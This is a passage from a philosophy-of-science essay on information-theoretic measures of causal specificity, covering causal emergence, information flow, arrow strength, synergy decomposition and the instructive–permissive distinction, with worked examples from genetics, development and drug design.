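| Gene in the two-version strain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DNA (four sequences) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Polymerase | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Woodward has since revised his definition of proportionality so that it no longer rules out detail that makes no difference to the effect. Kinney and Lombrozo point out that under the newer version, a dial with five "on" positions and five "off" positions is just as proportional a cause of a lamp's state as a switch. But the dial scores 0.3 on Gebharter and Eronen's measure, while the switch scores 1.

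They find that a higher-level cause can be more proportional than the brain states that realise it, but needn't be. Suppose four brain states are equally likely and each leads to a different later brain state. In each set of four, the first two realise one mental state and the other two realise another. The earlier mental state is then the more proportional cause of the later *mental* state, scoring 1 against 0.5 for the earlier brain state. The scores are reversed if the effect is the later *brain* state. The right grain for the cause therefore depends on the grain of the effect.

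A higher-level cause can never be more *specific* than its realisers, however. In another of Gebharter and Eronen's examples, the first two of four equally likely brain states realise one mental state, and the other two realise a different one. The probability that a certain later mental state follows is 50% for the first brain state, 80% for the second and 20% for each of the others. The brain state provides about 0.19 bits of information about the later mental state, and the earlier mental state provides about 0.16 bits. The earlier mental state is still the more proportional cause, with a score of 0.085 against the brain state's 0.069, because it is much simpler to describe. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that higher-level causes have no causal power beyond that of their realisers, and that proportionality is more or less irrelevant to whether they have such power. They allow that a higher-level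 explanation can be as good as a lower-level one if the extra detail provides no further information about the effect.

Their result about specificity is correct for the probabilities they use. They assume that interventions keep the frequencies with which the states occur in the population, so moving from brain states to mental states merges states and carries over their probabilities, which can't add information. But the same reasoning applies to every finer description, including those that add only irrelevant detail. "Scarlet" and the other exact shades are together at least as specific a cause of the pigeon's pecking as "red" and "not red". The result therefore counts against the claim that mental states add control, but not against the view that a good explanation should leave out irrelevant detail, which was the original reason for caring about proportionality.

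Their doubts about how often higher-level causes are the more proportional ones are less convincing. They point out that a mental state is guaranteed to be at least as proportional as the brain states that realise it if those states all have the same effect, and that this condition is very fragile. It fails, for example, if one realiser produces the effect with a probability of 0.7 and another with a probability of 0.69. But if those two realisers are equally common, ignoring the difference between them loses less than 0.0001 bits, which couldn't outweigh a clear advantage in simplicity. They themselves show that a mental state can be more proportional even when its realisers differ by more than this.

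### Causal emergence

Some complex-systems researchers argue that a coarser description of a system can carry more causal information than a finer one, which they call causal emergence. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains it with a measure called effective information. To calculate it, we set a system to each of its n possible states with probability 1/n and find the mutual information between the state we set and the state that follows. Effective information is therefore mutual causal information where the cause is the system's present state, the effect is its next state, and all causes are equally probable.

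Hoel's example is a system with eight states. If it is in any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, with equal probability. If it is in the eighth, it stays there. When we set all eight states equally often, each of them is also equally likely to come next, so H(E) is 3 bits. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits of uncertainty if it is one of the seven, and none if it is the eighth. The effective information is

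$$3 - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 7 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

If we merge the first seven states into one, for both the cause and the effect, the system has two states and always stays in the one it is in. Setting each state half the time gives 1 bit of effective information, an apparent gain of 0.46 bits over the finer description.

The gain comes entirely from the new probabilities. Merging changed how often we set the eighth state, from one time in eight to one time in two. If we carry the original probabilities over, we set the merged state seven times in eight and the eighth state one time in eight, and the information is

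$$-\tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{7}{8} - \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\tfrac{1}{8} \approx 0.54 \text{ bits},$$

exactly as before. We can also get 1 bit without merging anything, by setting the eighth state half the time and each of the others one time in fourteen.

| Description | How often we set the eighth state | Information about the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Eight states | 1/8 | 0.54 bits |
| Two states | 1/8 | 0.54 bits |
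| Eight states | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Two states | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The original figure also depends on how many states we divide the random part of the system into. If 999 states led at random to one another and one led to itself, the effective information would be only 0.011 bits, though the two-state description would still give 1 bit.

A system without randomness can show the same kind of gain. Hoel describes a network of six logic gates with 64 states, each with a definite successor. Many states share a successor, so the effective information is only 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. A coarser description with eight equally likely states, each with its own successor, gives 3 bits. If the probabilities were carried over from the 64 states instead, it could give at most 2.43. Even with equal probabilities, merging states does not always raise effective information. *Emergence and Causality in Complex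 Systems* (2023) describes a network in which one way of merging states raises it from 1.15 to 1.55 bits and another lowers it to 0.18.

Hoel acknowledges the change of distribution. He compares a system to a communication channel with a fixed capacity. In this comparison, setting all the detailed states equally often uses the channel inefficiently, and a coarser description acts as a better code. This is a fair account of the mathematics, since the eight-state system has a capacity of 1 bit. But the detailed description has that capacity too, as the third row of the table shows, so the example doesn't show that the coarse description has causal powers the detailed one lacks.

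Others have criticised the assumption of equal probabilities. *Causal Emergence* (2022) argues that this distribution is external to the system, and that Hoel's merged states make interventions ambiguous. Hoel sets a merged state by averaging over its members, but if the members have different effects, the result depends on which one an experimenter produces. The computer scientist Aaronson also criticised the theory in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts one objection it attributes to him, that overall effective information shows no gain if the states keep their observed frequencies, but reports a gain with other measures of causation.

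Some of those measures rise because they share a common ingredient, *sufficiency*, which is the probability of the effect given the cause. In the eight-state system, each of the first seven states leads to any particular successor with a probability of 1/7. After merging, the merged state leads to itself with a probability of 1. Sufficiency rises because the effect is now less precise and therefore easier to guarantee.

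Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges the criticism of equal probabilities and rebuilds the theory on sufficiency and *necessity*, which is high if the effect rarely happens without the cause. The new version still treats the states at each scale as equally likely, but it measures gains in quantities that run from 0 to 1, such as effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. In the eight-state example, this ratio rises from 0.18 to 1. If we carry the probabilities over to the merged states instead, it still rises, to 0.54, because the same 0.54 bits are divided by log₂ 2 rather than log₂ 8. This kind of gain therefore does not depend on making the merged states equally likely.

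According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later work also requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. Hoel's first example easily meets this requirement, because knowing only that the system is in one of the first seven states lets one predict its next detailed state just as accurately as knowing exactly which one it is in.

Merging those seven states therefore brings the description much closer to one-to-one without adding any control. When the probabilities are carried over, the normalised variation of causal information falls from 0.90 to 0, while the mutual causal information stays at 0.54 bits. The eight-state description distinguished seven settings that all had the same effect, and seven outcomes that no setting could control individually.

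## Several causes acting together

So far we have scored causes one at a time, either holding everything else fixed or letting it vary in the background. When causes interact, that choice can determine whether a cause gets a score above zero. The staircase lamp can again serve as an example, but this time its two switches, A and B, are not connected, and a separate fair coin toss sets each one. The lamp, E, is on if the switch positions differ, so E = A XOR B.

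As before, setting one switch while the other is random provides no information about the lamp, so A and B each score 0 bits. But if B stays in one position, A determines the lamp and scores 1 bit. Setting both switches also provides 1 bit, since the lamp has only two states. We can divide that total with the same kind of sum that divided a transcript's entropy between DNA and splicing:

$$I(E; do(A,B)) = I(E; do(A)) + I(E; do(B) \mid do(A)) = 0 + 1 \text{ bit}.$$

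Here we credit the whole bit to B, but if we took the switches in the other order, we would credit it to A, and neither division is better.

The zeros depend on the coins being exactly fair. If B is up only one time in ten and A is still fair, A alone scores 0.53 bits, because the lamp usually follows it. B alone still scores 0, but it adds 0.47 bits once we know A.

When fair coins set the switches, both score zero, even though moving either one always changes the light. This counts against the claim by Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz that causation is equivalent to non-zero specificity. To make the claim true, we have to hold fixed the other causes of E, but not the variables through which A acts. A radio's dial works by changing a signal inside the set, and if we held that signal fixed, the dial would score zero. So, provided every setting of A has non-zero probability, A is a cause of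 E if and only if, for some route from A to E, there is a way of holding fixed the variables off that route that gives A a score above zero. This is close to Woodward's definition of a cause, expressed in bits. It doesn't determine which score to use for ranking causes, because A's score can change with the values at which we hold the other variables.

### Backup causes

Suppose the mains supply A lights a corridor, and a battery B switches on whenever the mains fails. The corridor is lit whether we set the mains to on or off, so A scores 0 bits. A scores 1 bit if we disconnect the battery, but 0 if we keep it on all the time. Here we have to hold B off to reveal A's influence, whereas with the two switches we could hold B in either position.

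Describing the effect in more detail can also reveal A's influence, as it did for Lewis's rock-throwers. If the battery gives a dimmer light and E represents the brightness, A's score is 1 bit with the battery still connected.

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) discusses a backup system in which no part is primary. A sender copies one random bit onto several wires, and a receiver accepts the value that most of them carry. With three wires, changing one makes no difference because the other two still form a majority. Each wire therefore scores 0, although together the three carry the whole bit. To detect a wire's influence, we have to hold the other two at opposite values, which never happens in normal operation. The wire then scores 1 bit. If separate coin tosses set all three, each wire scores 0.19 bits.

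A value of zero in such a system may therefore mean only that something else could produce the same effect. This is also a problem for ranking the parts of neural networks, since one part can compensate for another.

### Causes in a chain

In a chain, A affects B and B affects E, with no other route from A to E. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a message, 0 or 1, that each messenger occasionally reverses. If A sends either message with equal probability, and B and E each reverse what they receive one time in ten, A provides 0.53 bits of information about B. E's message differs from A's 18% of the time, so A provides only 0.32 bits about E, while B provides 0.53.

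This follows from a general result called the data-processing inequality. If A affects E only through B, then A adds nothing about E once we know B, so the information that A and B jointly provide about E is just the information that B provides. Dividing it in the other order gives

$$I(E;B) = I(E;A) + I(E;B \mid A),$$

or 0.53 = 0.32 + 0.21 bits in the example. The last term can't be negative, so A can't provide more information about E than B does. The result carries over to interventions on A because, as Simoes and colleagues proved, H(E | do(A)) is an ordinary conditional entropy in a system where someone has randomised A. In a chain of ten such steps, the first message would provide only 0.008 bits about the last.

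Mutual causal information therefore favours causes close to the effect. Messenger RNA scores at least as high as DNA for the sequence of a protein, and the current in a loudspeaker's wire scores at least as high as the radio's dial for the sound. The scores are equal if no information is lost between the earlier cause and the later one. Fine-grained influence, measured this way, can't explain why anyone would cite the DNA rather than the messenger RNA.

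But the inequality assumes that B varies only as it does when we set A. If we set B independently, we have to choose a new intervention distribution for it, and either cause can score higher. Suppose each messenger copies perfectly, so that A scores 1 bit. If we set B to 1 nine times in ten, B scores only 0.47 bits. If B has eight states, each with its own effect, and A can produce only two of them, then setting all eight equally often gives B 3 bits. While we are setting B independently, A makes no difference to E.

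The inequality also assumes that nothing else affects both B and E. Suppose A is a one-bit message, B is the message encrypted with a random key, and E is the result of decrypting B with the same key. Setting A determines E, so A scores 1 bit. Setting B without knowing the key leaves E random, so B scores 0, even though A affects E only through B.

### Information flow

Some measures deal with other variables explicitly, by taking in the whole diagram of causes and effects. Ay and Polani compare their information flow to following a river by adding a dye that doesn't occur in it naturally. *Information flows in causal networks* defines the flow from A to E while an experimenter holds a set of other variables S fixed:

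$$I(A \to E \mid do(S)) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a p(a \mid do(s)) \sum_e p(e \mid do(a,s)) \log_2 \frac{p(e \mid do(a,s))}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid do(s))\, p(e \mid do(a',s))}.$$

We set S to one of its values, s. We then set A, choosing each value as often as it would occur naturally once S is set to s, and measure how much information the setting provides about E. Finally, we average over the values of S. If S is empty, the result is mutual causal information calculated from the natural frequencies of A. For the unlinked switches, the flow from A to E is 0 bits with nothing fixed and 1 bit with B fixed.

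Holding a variable fixed can also reveal the influence of an earlier cause. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, a random bit W is copied to X and to Y, and Z is X XOR Y. W is like a master switch that moves both staircase switches together, so the lamp never comes on. The flow from W to Z is therefore zero. Holding Y fixed lets W control the lamp through X, and the flow becomes 1 bit. In a simple chain, holding the middle variable fixed stops the flow instead. According to *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008), measuring only the direct flow requires holding fixed either all the other sources or enough of them to block every indirect path.

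Information flow can be zero from a cause that another cause controls, even when the effect depends on both. Suppose a linkage makes switch B follow switch A, and a lamp depends on both switches in the same way. With B held in place, the flow from A to the lamp is 1 bit. With A held in place, the flow from B to the lamp is zero, because the formula sets B only to values it would naturally take, and the linkage allows only one. In a 2006 preprint, Ay and Polani stated that zero flow implies causal independence as long as every value of the fixed variables has some probability. The linked switches meet that condition, so it isn't enough. Every value of the cause must also remain possible once the other variables are fixed.

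*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises the more general worry that interventions disturb a system, so it is unclear how much of the flow they reveal exists without them. This matters most for describing what normally happens in the system, and less for specificity, which concerns what would happen if someone changed the cause.

### The strength of an arrow

Janzing and colleagues intervene on the connection between two variables and leave the variables themselves alone. They treat an arrow from A to E as a wire, cut it, and feed the loose end with random values that have the same frequencies as A but are independent of everything else. A still affects its other effects, and B still reaches E. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the system's normal behaviour and its behaviour after the cut, which is the average number of extra bits one would need to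 record the normal behaviour using a code designed for the cut system. If A and B are the only direct causes of E, this is

$$\mathfrak{C}_{A \to E} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \sum_e p(e \mid a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(e \mid a,b)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(e \mid a',b)}.$$

In one example, older people are more eager to get a vaccine that often fails at their age. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. The arrow's strength measures how much the pattern of infections would then change.

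For the unlinked switches, each arrow into the lamp has a strength of 1 bit. When causes are independent, the strength equals the conditional mutual information I(A; E | B). The two measures differ for the linked switches. The conditional mutual information is zero, because the lamp is always off and A's position can be inferred from B's. But each arrow still has a strength of 1 bit, because cutting either wire would leave the lamp on half the time. The value of 1 bit seems better, since the lamp stays off only because both wires work.

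These strengths don't add up to a total. Cutting both wires of the linked lamp also scores 1 bit. If the linked switches are both up nine times in ten, cutting one wire scores 0.47 bits and cutting both only 0.29, because the two random inputs often match. By contrast, one random bit copied to ten receivers exerts 10 bits of influence. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that the strength of an arrow is independent of how its starting variable depends on that variable's own causes, and so shouldn't be read as a contribution. In the chain of messengers, the arrow from B to E scores 0.53 bits however much of that information B merely passed on from A, and A has no arrow to E that could be measured.

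### Direct and indirect effects

Information flow and arrow strength both average over the settings of a cause. Schamberg and colleagues score a single setting, using what they call specific mutual information. "Specific" here means that the score belongs to one value of the cause, and has nothing to do with Woodward's two notions. For the total effect of setting A to a, nothing else is fixed, and the score is

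$$\sum_e p(e \mid do(a)) \log_2 \frac{p(e \mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(e \mid do(a'))}.$$

The total effect of setting A to a measures how much the probabilities of the effect would change compared with letting A vary naturally. Suppose a cause is present one time in seven, and the effect follows 80% of the time when it is present and 10% of the time when it is absent. The total effect is 1.2 bits for "present" and 0.05 bits for "absent". The information flow is their weighted average, 0.22 bits, which doesn't show how much difference the cause makes when it is present. In a more extreme case, winning a lottery greatly changes how much a person spends, but so few people win that the lottery provides almost no information about spending.

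Schamberg and colleagues then separate the routes by which a cause acts. They use the standard example of a contraceptive pill that may raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. We measure the controlled direct effect by holding the intermediate variable at a chosen value. We measure the natural direct effect by letting the intermediate variable behave as it would after do(a), and comparing setting the direct input to a with letting that input vary naturally. We measure the natural indirect effect by keeping the direct input at a and comparing the intermediate variable's behaviour after do(a) with its natural behaviour.

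If B follows A through the linkage, moving A never turns on the lamp, so the total effect is 0 bits. But the natural direct and indirect effects are each 1 bit, because breaking either route would make the lamp random. These two effects needn't add up to the total, because every score measures the size of a change and so can't be negative, even when the two routes cancel out.

The table gives each measure of A's effect on E, in bits, averaged over A's settings. The mains supply is on half the time, and the chain is the one whose messengers reverse one message in ten.

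| Measure | Unlinked switches | Linked switches | Mains and battery | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow, nothing fixed (average total effect) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Information flow, B fixed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Arrow strength | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | no arrow |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Natural indirect effect | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

The top row measures what changing A would do to the system as it stands, even where the values are zero. Either the flow with B fixed or the arrow strength can be used to check whether E's mechanism uses A at all.

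Schamberg and colleagues also offer a way to reduce the advantage of causes close to the effect. They score the middle messenger, B, given what A sent, so B is credited only with the difference it makes to a message already on its way. If B passes the message on correctly, its effect on E is 0.04 bits. If B reverses it, the effect is 1.79 bits. The average is 0.21 bits, less than A's 0.32, so A now ranks above B. But the strength of an arrow then depends on what comes before its starting variable, which violates the locality that Janzing and colleagues wanted. The better measure depends on whether we want to know who determined the message or which connection carried it.

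### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Another approach divides up the information that two causes jointly provide. *Redundant* information (R) is what either cause provides by itself, *unique* information (U) is what only one of them provides, and *synergistic* information (S) is available only from the two together. The parts must satisfy

$$I(E;A,B) = R + U_A + U_B + S, \qquad I(E;A) = R + U_A, \qquad I(E;B) = R + U_B.$$

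For the unlinked switches, I(E; A) and I(E; B) are both zero, so the one bit that A and B together provide about E is synergistic. If A and B are always equal and E matches them, the bit is redundant. If E copies A, and B is independent of both, the bit is unique to A.

Most cases are less clear, because there are four unknowns and only three equations. Suppose a safe opens only if two people turn their keys, and each independently does so half the time. Knowing whether one key was turned provides 0.31 bits about whether the safe opens, and knowing this for both keys provides 0.81. The redundant part can be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits under these equations, and the synergistic part is always 0.19 bits larger. We need a further definition to fix the shares, and they depend on which one we adopt.

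These divisions are often based on observation alone. In *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024) calculate how much information past observations of some variables give about the later state of another, and call the parts of this information causality. They argue that experiments are often expensive or, as with the stock market of 2008, impossible. Their method gave results consistent with the known dependencies on all 17 test systems, which included predator-prey models and turbulence data. They also calculate a "causality leak", the share of uncertainty about the effect that the observed variables leave unexplained.

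Still, different causes can produce the same observations. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, X and Y both copy a random bit, and Z copies X. X and Y always agree, so the equations give 1 bit of redundant information about Z and no unique information. The data would be identical if Z copied Y instead. The leak is zero in both cases, so it does not reveal that the cause is ambiguous.

Transfer entropy, a popular measure of how much one process's past helps to predict another's next state, has a similar weakness. If two processes copy each other's last state at every step, transfer entropy can be zero in both directions, because each process's own past already predicts its next state. It is also zero if each process reverses its own last state and ignores the other. Information flow is 1 bit in the first case and zero in the second. *Information Flows?* (2015) adds that transfer entropy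 can attribute to a single source an influence that can't be localised there, as when two causes matter only in combination.

Interventions remove this ambiguity about what Z copies, and the same equations still apply. If separate coin tosses set X and Y, and Z copies X, then X provides 1 bit of unique information about Z, and Y provides none.

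## Whether the more specific cause explains more

A radio's dial gives finer control over the programme than its switch does, but it does not follow that an explanation of what we hear should cite the dial and leave the switch in the background. Waters's defence of DNA needs this further claim, because a follower of Mill can grant that DNA gives finer control than RNA polymerase and still deny that DNA deserves priority in an explanation.

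An argument for the further claim can start from Woodward's view that explanations answer questions about what would have happened otherwise:

1. To explain an effect is to show how it would have been different if its causes had been different.
2. The more questions of this kind an explanation answers, the better it is.
3. A more specific cause lets us answer more of them.

Step 1 is the most secure. Lüchinger (2022), in *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, discusses a man who takes contraceptive pills. He is certain not to become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

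Step 3 holds in simple cases. If each of a dial's twenty positions brings in a different station, we can say what we would hear at each of the twenty, while with a switch we can give only two such answers. But a measure in bits is not a count of answers. Ferreira Ruiz argues that fine-grained influence has two components, repertoire, which is how many states the cause and the effect have, and connectedness, which is how close the mapping between them is to one-to-one. Neither implies the other. A switch that controls one lamp has a tiny repertoire and perfect connectedness, so we could call it minimally specific based on the first or maximally specific based on the second.

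One of her examples shows how hard it is to combine the two. A driver in a small village has a radio dial with four positions, each tuned to a different station. Another driver's dial has twenty positions, but twelve play the same Genesis programme, three play the same country music, and the other five each play something different. If all positions on each dial are equally likely, the first dial scores 2 bits and the second 1.93, although the second offers seven programmes instead of four.

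Ferreira Ruiz concludes that we must either compare causes on each component separately or accept that the combined notion won't always rank them. She is wrong to object that mutual causal information considers only one setting of the cause, since it averages over all of them. But her main point holds, because only Shannon's formula ranks the two dials.

Step 2 is the weakest because the extra answers may be irrelevant. Suppose someone asks why a radio is silent when its power is off. No dial position would have produced sound, so the dial's position doesn't explain the silence, even if the dial can select a thousand stations.

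*Causal selection in context* gives the example of phenylketonuria, in which the severity of the symptoms varies finely with how much phenylalanine the patient eats, and much less regularly with which mutation the patient has. Diet is therefore the more specific cause of severity, yet biologists call the disease genetic. One good reason is that everyone eats phenylalanine but few people have the mutations, so the mutations explain why some people fall ill and others don't. Diet is more likely to explain why a patient is worse this year than last.

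These examples don't rule out a weaker version of step 2. Ross (2017), in *Causal selection in biochemistry*, argues that biochemists select causes of metabolic processes for the control they provide over an outcome of interest. On this view, a cause deserves priority if it controls the difference we are asking about, and sometimes a switch controls that difference completely.

### Instructive and permissive causes

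In 1924, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells, now called the organizer, into a salamander embryo, which developed a second head. Biologists at first thought the organizer had sent detailed instructions for building the head. Further experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already build one and that the organizer had only triggered the process.

Biologists call a cause *instructive* if it shapes the outcome, and *permissive* if it only allows or triggers a process that other factors shape. They disagree about whether embryos contain any instructive signals of the kind biologists first imagined. Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones.

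Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, tests this suggestion on an imaginary device he calls a Waddington box. The name comes from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured development as marbles rolling down a landscape of valleys. An experimenter drops a ball into one of two slots, and it bounces off pins into one of four buckets. The slots represent the presence or absence of a signal like the organizer's, the pins represent genes, and the buckets represent tissue types. Calcott simulated 3,306,664 pin layouts.

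With all slots and layouts equally likely, the choice of slot provides 0.67 bits about the bucket, and the choice of layout only 0.26. The signal is therefore more specific than the genes, which is the opposite of what Woodward's suggestion requires. The choice of layout provides less information because many layouts differ mainly in where they send balls from each slot. In one layout, the left slot leads to the two left-hand buckets and the right slot to the other two. In another, a ball from either slot can reach any bucket. But if we choose the slot at random, both layouts send between 22% and 28% of balls to each bucket.

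Calcott therefore measures the pins' control over a different effect, the *mapping* from slots to buckets, meaning the probability of each bucket given each slot. The layouts produce 5,683 different mappings, and the choice of layout provides about 8.2 bits about which mapping we get. He calls this a hierarchical analysis, because it measures one cause's control over how another cause works. Similarly, in the staircase lamp example, if switch B is random, switch A provides no information about whether the lamp is on, but 1 bit about whether moving B up turns the lamp on or off.

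Calcott also needs to say what makes the slots a good trigger. In the layout that divides the buckets into left and right pairs, each slot leads to either bucket of its pair with equal probability. Another layout funnels each slot into a single bucket. The slots provide 1 bit in both, but only the funnel makes them a reliable switch. Calcott calls a cause *precise* if setting it leaves no uncertainty about the effect:

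$$H(E \mid do(C)) = 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad I(E; do(C)) = H(E).$$

On Calcott's account, a permissive cause is a simple switch that is precise only because of the background, and an instructive cause gives fine control over that background. This changes what DNA is supposed to be specific for. Most of the dispute about parity concerned the sequences that code for proteins, but Calcott draws attention to regulatory sequences, which affect when and where a cell uses a gene. He suggests that DNA is a specific cause of how cells respond to signals.

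This seems to describe the organizer better than comparing two scores for the same effect does. But it doesn't give genes priority in general. Calcott counts all the layouts as equally likely, and the genes of a single embryo hardly vary, so the 8.2 bits represent changes that could occur over evolutionary time. They are relevant to why salamanders evolved cells that respond to the organizer by building a head. The transplant explains why the treated embryo has two heads and its untreated siblings have one, although it provides at most 1 bit. Calcott says he is describing how one cause explains the working of another, which he distinguishes from selecting the more important cause.

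### Bourrat's criticism

In *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, Bourrat (2019) mainly objects that Calcott overlooked Woodward's other notion, one-to-one specificity. Precision requires H(E | do(C)) to be zero, and that quantity is one of the two terms in the variation of causal information. Bourrat's normalised measure distinguishes Calcott's two layouts, giving 0.5 for the one that divides the buckets into pairs and 0 for the funnel.

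Bourrat then defends Woodward's suggestion by using both measures. A cause is instructive if it has more mutual causal information than the other causes of the same effect and is closer to one-to-one, and permissive if it has less information and is further from one-to-one. If a radio is on half the time and has eight stations, the dial cannot be classified as either. Like DNA with eight sequences, it provides more information than the other cause but is slightly further from one-to-one. With sixteen stations, the dial provides more information and is closer to one-to-one, so it counts as instructive.

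Bourrat's definition does badly on the Waddington box. Calcott, in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, objects that neither the slots nor the pins would count as instructive, since both have low scores. But the definition is comparative, which makes the result worse. The slots provide more information about the buckets than the pins do, and their relation to the buckets is closer to one-to-one, with a normalised variation of at most 0.71, against about 0.99 for the pins. Merging all the pin layouts that produce the same mapping would lower the pins' figure only to about 0.97. The slots, which represent the signal, would therefore be the instructive cause, and the pins, which represent the genes, would be the permissive one.

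The disagreement is partly about words. Bourrat replies in *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity* that many biologists use "permissive" for background conditions. For example, the biologist Scott Gilbert calls the signal that makes part of an embryo develop into a lens instructive, and the molecules that support the cells permissive. Bourrat's definition may fit that usage, but it doesn't fit the organizer, which biologists call permissive although it is clearly the trigger.

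Bourrat is right that precision is half of one-to-one specificity, but it may be the half that matters for a developmental switch. If several chemicals can each trigger the development of the same organ, the mapping from chemical to organ is further from one-to-one, but each chemical is still a reliable trigger.

### Changing the probability of an effect

Many philosophers have thought that a good explanation makes a large difference to how probable the effect is. Lüchinger asks whether specificity already includes this *probabilistic difference-making*. For each state of the cause, he compares its probability when a given effect occurs with its probability when the effect doesn't occur, and combines the differences into one score. He then calculates this score and mutual causal information for 729 combinations of probabilities, using causes and effects with two states each.

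The two measures usually, but not always, rise and fall together. In the table, the effect has an overall probability of 42% in both cases.

| How often the cause is present | Probability of effect without cause | Probability of effect with cause | Mutual causal information | Lüchinger's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 60% | 0.011 bits | 0.062 |
| 40% | 50% | 30% | 0.029 bits | 0.046 |

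Lüchinger concludes that specificity doesn't contain probabilistic difference-making, and that accounts of explanation built on specificity, proportionality and stability may be incomplete. He accepts that his argument would be weaker if his score is a bad measure. There is some reason to doubt the score, since both causes in the table change the probability of the effect by 20 percentage points, yet it ranks one well above the other.

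His conclusion doesn't depend on that score, though. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, argues for a simpler measure of the strength of a cause c for an effect e:

$$P(e \mid do(c)) - P(e \mid do(\text{not } c)).$$

Sprenger shows that only a difference of this general kind satisfies a natural condition on combining outcomes. For example, if we widen the effect from "passes with honours" to "passes", the strength of the cause should rise only if the cause also makes a pass without honours more likely.

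Strength and specificity can rank causes in opposite orders. Suppose one person in a thousand takes a poison that always kills, and nobody else dies. The poison has the maximum strength of 1 but provides only 0.011 bits of information about who dies. Now suppose half of all patients receive a treatment that raises their chance of recovery from 30% to 70%. The treatment has a strength of only 0.4 but provides 0.12 bits about who recovers. Yet the poison is a completely satisfactory explanation of a poisoned man's death. Its low score reflects how rarely people take it, which has no bearing on why he died.

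### The success of genetics

Philosophers often support the link between specificity and explanation by citing explanations that scientists admire, many of which come from genetics. In *Causal selection in context*, Farrell argues that this sample is biased, because philosophers can only examine the successful explanations we already have. Geneticists have excellent tools, many of which exploit the pairing of bases between DNA and RNA. Success with these tools leads to more research of the same kind, and so to more explanations that cite genes. If DNA is often a specific cause, specific causes will be common among admired explanations even if specificity doesn't make an explanation better.

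Farrell supports this with Helen Longino's study of research on human behaviour, which found that researchers mostly take up work from within their own approach. She also notes that researchers using genetic tools don't always use the fine control that DNA offers. They can turn a gene's activity down by degrees, but they also learn a great deal by disabling a gene completely, which is a switch-like intervention.

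This is a good objection to inferring the value of specificity from what biologists admire. It is weaker against the argument from Woodward's view of explanation, which doesn't rely on anyone's admiration. It also doesn't show that the bias is large. To show that, we would need to compare genetics with fields that had equally good tools for manipulating less specific causes.

### Drugs that bind one target

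Drug designers have a practical reason to want specific causes, but they use "specific" in a different sense. In the 1870s, Paul Ehrlich noticed that certain dyes stained only particular parts of a cell. He later hoped for a "magic bullet", a drug that would act on a disease and leave the rest of the body alone. Lean (2020) analyses the modern version of this idea in *Binding Specificity and Causal Selection in Drug Design*. A drug's affinity for a protein is how strongly the drug binds to it. Its binding specificity is its affinity for the target protein relative to its affinity for other proteins, called decoys.

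Chemists describe affinity by the dissociation constant K, the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the protein, so a lower K means stronger binding. In the simplest case, a drug at concentration L occupies a fraction L/(L + K) of the protein. As an invented example, suppose K is 1 nanomolar for the target and 1,000 nanomolar for a decoy. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, the drug occupies 91% of the target and 1% of the decoy. Another drug, with a K of 0.1 nanomolar for both proteins, binds the target more strongly but occupies 99% of each, so it isn't specific to the target.

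A drug that blocks a protein has little fine-grained influence, because the protein is either blocked or not. Lean argues that binding specificity is valuable anyway, because it makes drugs useful as experimental interventions. If a drug acts on only one protein and the patient's blood pressure falls, researchers can attribute the fall to that protein, whereas with a drug that acts on twenty proteins, they can't tell which was responsible. Binding specificity therefore helps researchers find an explanation, but it doesn't make the drug itself a better explanation.

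Drug designers' purposes affect what counts as specific here. Designers sometimes want a drug to act on a whole family of related proteins, and then the other members are targets, not decoys. Lean compares the distinction between targets and decoys to the one between garden plants and weeds.

### Effects as unordered labels

A drug designer also cares which decoy a drug binds, since blocking one protein may be harmless and blocking another may stop the heart. Mutual causal information can't represent this difference because it depends only on the probabilities of the states, not on any order or distance between them. Swapping the labels "harmless" and "fatal" would leave the score unchanged.

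Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, does take distance into account. The variance of a numerical effect is its average squared distance from the mean, and the method calculates what share of the variance each cause accounts for. Suppose that a plant is 100 cm tall without help, that fertiliser adds 40 cm, and that a lamp with four settings adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 cm. If we choose the lamp setting and whether to use fertiliser independently, with all options equally likely, there are eight equally likely heights. Analysis of variance then ranks the fertiliser above the lamp, while mutual information reverses the order.

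| Cause | Mutual causal information | Variance due to the cause | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser (adds 0 or 40 cm) | 1 bit | 400 cm² | 99.7% |
| Lamp (adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 cm) | 2 bits | 1.25 cm² | 0.3% |

The lamp scores higher in bits because its settings produce four different heights instead of two, even though the differences are too small to notice. If its settings added 0, 100, 200 and 300 cm instead, its share of the variance would rise to 96.9%, but it would still score 2 bits.

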